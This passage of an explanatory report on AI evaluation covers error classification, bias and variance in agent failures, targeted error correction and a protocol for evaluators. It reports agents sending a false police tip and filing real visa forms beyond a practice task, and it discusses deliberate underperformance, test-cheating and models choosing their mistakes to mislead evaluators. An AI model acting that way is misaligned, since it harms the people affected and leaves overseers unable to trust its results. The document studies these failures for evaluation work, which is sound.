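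Detection was also poor. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their records only after the company told them about it in October. The website had marked it as spam, so no detective had seen it.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, describes a similar failure with a different cause. A model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, the model went to the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

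Evaluators could record two judgements for each of an agent's actions: whether the agent acted competently, and whether it should have acted at all. The police tip would do well on competence but fail on whether it should have been sent. Neither judgement shows why the agent acted. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but a model trying to mislead the police could have sent the same tip.

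Other actions can look like ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's case studies of models acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions include one in which an agent mislabelled a transcript. A single wrong label looks like carelessness, but that explanation would be less likely if the agent labelled the same transcript fifty times and made the same mistake each time.

### The same mistake or a different one each time?

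Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repetition of this kind to ask how advanced AI might fail. It might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers' main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the model's answers vary but their average is right.

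Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure the squared distance between answers. Hägele and colleagues tried three versions of the split, including this one, and all three gave similar results. The examples in the table are invented.

| How often the model picks each option | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
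|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| A 70%, B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

A model that guesses blindly gets only 50%, because its average answer is wrong too.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of the error. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers split each model's attempts at the same task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

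That rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, though a model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already unsure. When the researchers instead told models to use more reasoning, the share due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

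Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. Their ability to learn the right goal improved faster with size than their ability to follow a long path to it steadily.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An agent often can't average its actions this way. For example, it can't average thirty tips to the police and send the result.

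The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Inferring a model's aims from these figures requires caution.

Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99% of runs and steals a password in the other 1%, always in the same way and for the same purpose. By the method in the table, 99% of its error comes from variance. A rare but deliberate action therefore looks like noise, even though evaluators worry most about rare actions.

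The choice of tasks matters too. On the programming tasks, error meant failing the tests that check the code, so a program that passed every test by cheating would have had no error to split. On science questions, a consistent wrong answer usually indicates a misconception rather than a goal the model is pursuing.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They believe their tasks rewarded something close to what people wanted. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate models' errors as the models improve. Their results are therefore better evidence about how models fail at a well-defined task than about whether a model has learned a bad goal.

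Bias and variance also differ from structure preservation. The table shows doses from four invented models, each asked three times about a 20 kg child and a 40 kg child. The correct doses are 100 mg and 200 mg. A model's answers preserve structure here if the heavier child gets the larger dose.

| Model | 20 kg child | 40 kg child | Source of error | Heavier child gets more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
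| Doubles the dose | 200, 200, 200 | 400, 400, 400 | Bias | Always |
| Unsteady | 80, 100, 120 | 180, 200, 220 | Variance | Always |
| Ignores weight | 150, 150, 150 | 150, 150, 150 | Bias | Never |
| Erratic | 250, 40, 10 | 240, 350, 10 | Variance | Once in three tries |

The first and third models are equally consistent, but only the first uses the child's weight. An evaluator who knew only that the errors came from bias couldn't predict what either would prescribe for a 60 kg teenager. An evaluator who also knew the kind of error would expect 600 mg from the first and 150 mg from the third.

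### Correcting the most dangerous mistakes

If some kinds of mistake are more dangerous than others, a system could try to catch those before anyone acts on them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, did this for image recognition. They wanted to reduce what they call non-human errors, such as taking a cat for a dog or a malignant skin lesion for a benign one. Confusing two breeds of cat, or two benign lesions, counted as human-like. Their method works in four steps:

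1. An ordinary image-recognition network gives each possible label a probability and picks the most probable one.
2. A second program looks at the probabilities and predicts whether that answer is wrong.
3. If so, a third program predicts whether the error is of the dangerous kind, with the answer in the wrong group.
4. If it is, the system switches to the most probable label in the other group. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

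For example, suppose the network gives a lesion a 45% chance of being a common mole and a 40% chance of being melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, so it classifies the lesion as a mole. If the other two programs flag this as a dangerous error, the system classifies it as melanoma instead.

The table shows the results. The first figure for skin lesions and the second for cats and dogs are calculated from the reported figures. The last column is the share of flagged answers that were wrong.

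| Images | Wrong group before | Wrong group after | Reduction | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 62% |
| Skin lesions | 14.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 66% |
| Prostate tissue | 9.0% | 7.9% | 12.6% | 49% |

The extra programs took only 0.1 milliseconds per image and didn't require retraining the network. The improvement for skin lesions is large enough to be useful. For prostate tissue, about half of the flags were false alarms, and some of those could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The error totals also combine missed cancers with healthy tissue that the system called cancerous. A hospital would need to see the two counts separately, because the total can fall while the number of missed cancers rises.

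"Non-human" is a misleading name for these errors because Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates defined them by group, without comparing them with people's answers. They accept that people make some of the same mistakes with skin lesions, and doctors sometimes mistake a melanoma for a mole. In the terms used here, the method targets structure-breaking errors, using a map that returns "cat" or "dog", or "benign" or "malignant".

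The errors that stayed within a group may not deserve much credit either. The network made 4,280 errors on the animals, and 57% of them got the species right. There were 12 breeds of cat and 25 of dog, with the same number of pictures of each breed. If the errors were spread evenly over the breeds, wrong labels chosen at random would have got the species right 55% of the time, almost as often as the network's did.

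This kind of correction can remove structure-breaking errors without changing what the network has learned. Evaluators should classify the network's original answers to test its competence, and the corrected answers to find out what patients will experience.

### A protocol for evaluators

The evidence from chess, medicine, translation and schools suggests how an evaluator could use an AI's mistakes without being misled by them. The dosing model illustrates this.

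1. **Fix the structure map.** The evaluators do this before seeing any answers. For doses, one map could be that the dose rises in proportion to weight, and a separate safety map could be that it stays below the toxic level. They try both on a few invented answers to find out whether the wording is clear.
2. **Estimate the chance rate.** Besides calculating the rate for blind guesses, they run a simple pattern-matcher, such as a program that copies the dose from the most similar prescription on file.
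3. **Choose items that separate surface from structure.** Two prescriptions could be worded almost identically but give the weight in kilograms in one and pounds in the other. The copying program's errors will show whether the items work.
4. **Grade blind.** At least two people classify each wrong answer without knowing which model gave it or what the evaluators hope to find. They report their agreement on wrong answers only. Oliveira and colleagues used a useful precaution: their analysts judged the chatbots' answers themselves before reading the evaluators' comments.
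5. **Check the predictions.** The evaluators use the error classes to predict which models will fail on a changed version of the task. They then test whether these predictions are better than ones based on accuracy alone.

The last step is to test whether the kind of mistake a model makes predicts how well it handles new cases. Suppose two dosing models are each right 95% of the time. The first model's wrong doses usually still rise in proportion to weight, while the second's usually don't. The evaluators then give both models a new drug with a different dose per kilogram. If the kind of mistake is informative, the first model should lose less accuracy than the second.

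One pair of models could give this result by luck, so a proper check might use 30 models. The evaluators would first predict each model's score on the changed task from its original accuracy. They would then predict it again from both its original accuracy and its number of structure-breaking errors per 1,000 questions, and see whether the predictions improve. They should leave each model out when fitting the formula that predicts its score, since adding any extra number improves the fit to the data used for fitting. Several versions of one model shouldn't count as separate models, because they probably share weaknesses.

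No published study seems to have made this comparison. On the coloured-grid puzzles, better solvers made somewhat better mistakes, but the researchers measured accuracy and mistake quality on the same puzzles. The study of altered riddles predicted failures on changed questions from how well models had memorised the originals, not from the kind of mistake they made.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained their error programs on one collection of animal pictures and used them on another from the web, where the programs slightly reduced dangerous errors. This shows that signs of a dangerous error can carry over to new pictures. But the programs relied on the network's probabilities for each picture and didn't predict which of several networks would fail.

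Until someone does that check, a high share of structure-preserving errors shouldn't count as a reason to trust a system in new conditions. But evaluators can already use error classes to decide what to test next. If a dosing model's mistakes all involve children under 10 kg, the next test should include many cases in that weight range.

### How many mistakes are enough?

Suppose a model makes 200 errors and 70% of them preserve the structure. The usual margin of error, which would cover the true share in about 95% of such samples, is

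1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.06

so the true share probably lies within about 6 percentage points of 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a chance rate of 50%, but not from one of 66%.

The difficulty is getting 200 errors from a model that rarely makes any.

| Accuracy | Items needed for about 200 errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 |
| 99% | 20,000 |
| 99.9% | 200,000 |

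Comparing two models takes more errors. An evaluator needs about 350 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 70% and 60%. If both models are 99% accurate, that means testing each on about 35,000 items. Both numbers have to be higher if many of the errors share a cause, such as confusing pounds with kilograms.

Running a model 20,000 times may be affordable, and a computer can find the wrong doses by comparing them with the right ones. Grading 200 errors at five minutes each would take each grader about 17 hours. The main obstacle is writing 20,000 good items, especially if each must separate surface from structure. A program can generate millions of arithmetic questions, but nobody can produce difficult X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis in such numbers.

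Harder items produce errors faster, but the errors may be different, as Hägele and colleagues found when they compared easy and hard questions. The results might therefore not apply to the everyday cases the system will handle. Asking the same question a hundred times also produces errors quickly, but it measures how consistent the model is on that question and provides little information about other questions.

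For very accurate systems, the method is most practical on narrow tasks whose answers a computer can check. An evaluator with only a dozen serious failures to study would learn more by investigating the cause of each than by calculating a percentage.

### Wrong on purpose

All of this assumes that the system is trying to give the right answer. Forensic psychologists can't assume that about the people they examine, who may gain from appearing ill or ignorant. They sometimes ask questions with two equally plausible answers and check whether the person scores worse than they would by guessing.

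Suppose a man accused of a robbery says he remembers nothing about it. A psychologist asks him 100 questions about the scene, such as whether the getaway car was red or blue. If he knows nothing, he should get about 50 right. The chance of getting 35 or fewer by guessing is about 0.2%, so a score of 35 suggests that he recognised some of the right answers and avoided them. If he knew 30 of the answers, deliberately got those wrong and guessed the other 70, he would be expected to score about 35.

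A low score doesn't prove that someone is faking. About two in 1,000 people who really were guessing would score 35 or lower, and a person might also have misunderstood how to mark the answers. A score near 50 doesn't prove honesty either, since a careful liar can get half the questions right. Psychologists therefore also compare mistakes on easy and hard questions. Honest mistakes become more common as questions get harder, while someone who is faking may miss easy and hard questions about equally often.

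AI models can also underperform on purpose, and a score below chance can be a sign of this. But on items that separate surface from structure, a model that relies on a shortcut could get 20 out of 100 without hiding anything. To test for hidden knowledge, evaluators should instead use items where neither option looks more likely to someone who doesn't know the answer.

Classifying mistakes is little help in safety evaluations, because a system that knows the right answer can choose what kind of mistake to make. If it knows that the right dose is 100 mg, it can answer 120 mg, which looks like an honest slip, or 20,000 mg, which looks like ignorance. Structure-preserving errors are evidence of competence only if the system isn't choosing its errors to influence the evaluator.

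Training could spoil the measure even if nobody intends to deceive. If developers rewarded the dosing model for wrong answers that rise in proportion to weight, it could learn to make proportional mistakes without getting more doses right. The new mistakes would also be harder for a pharmacist to spot. Developers who want to use the test should therefore keep its items, map and grades out of training, and reward the model only for getting the dose right.
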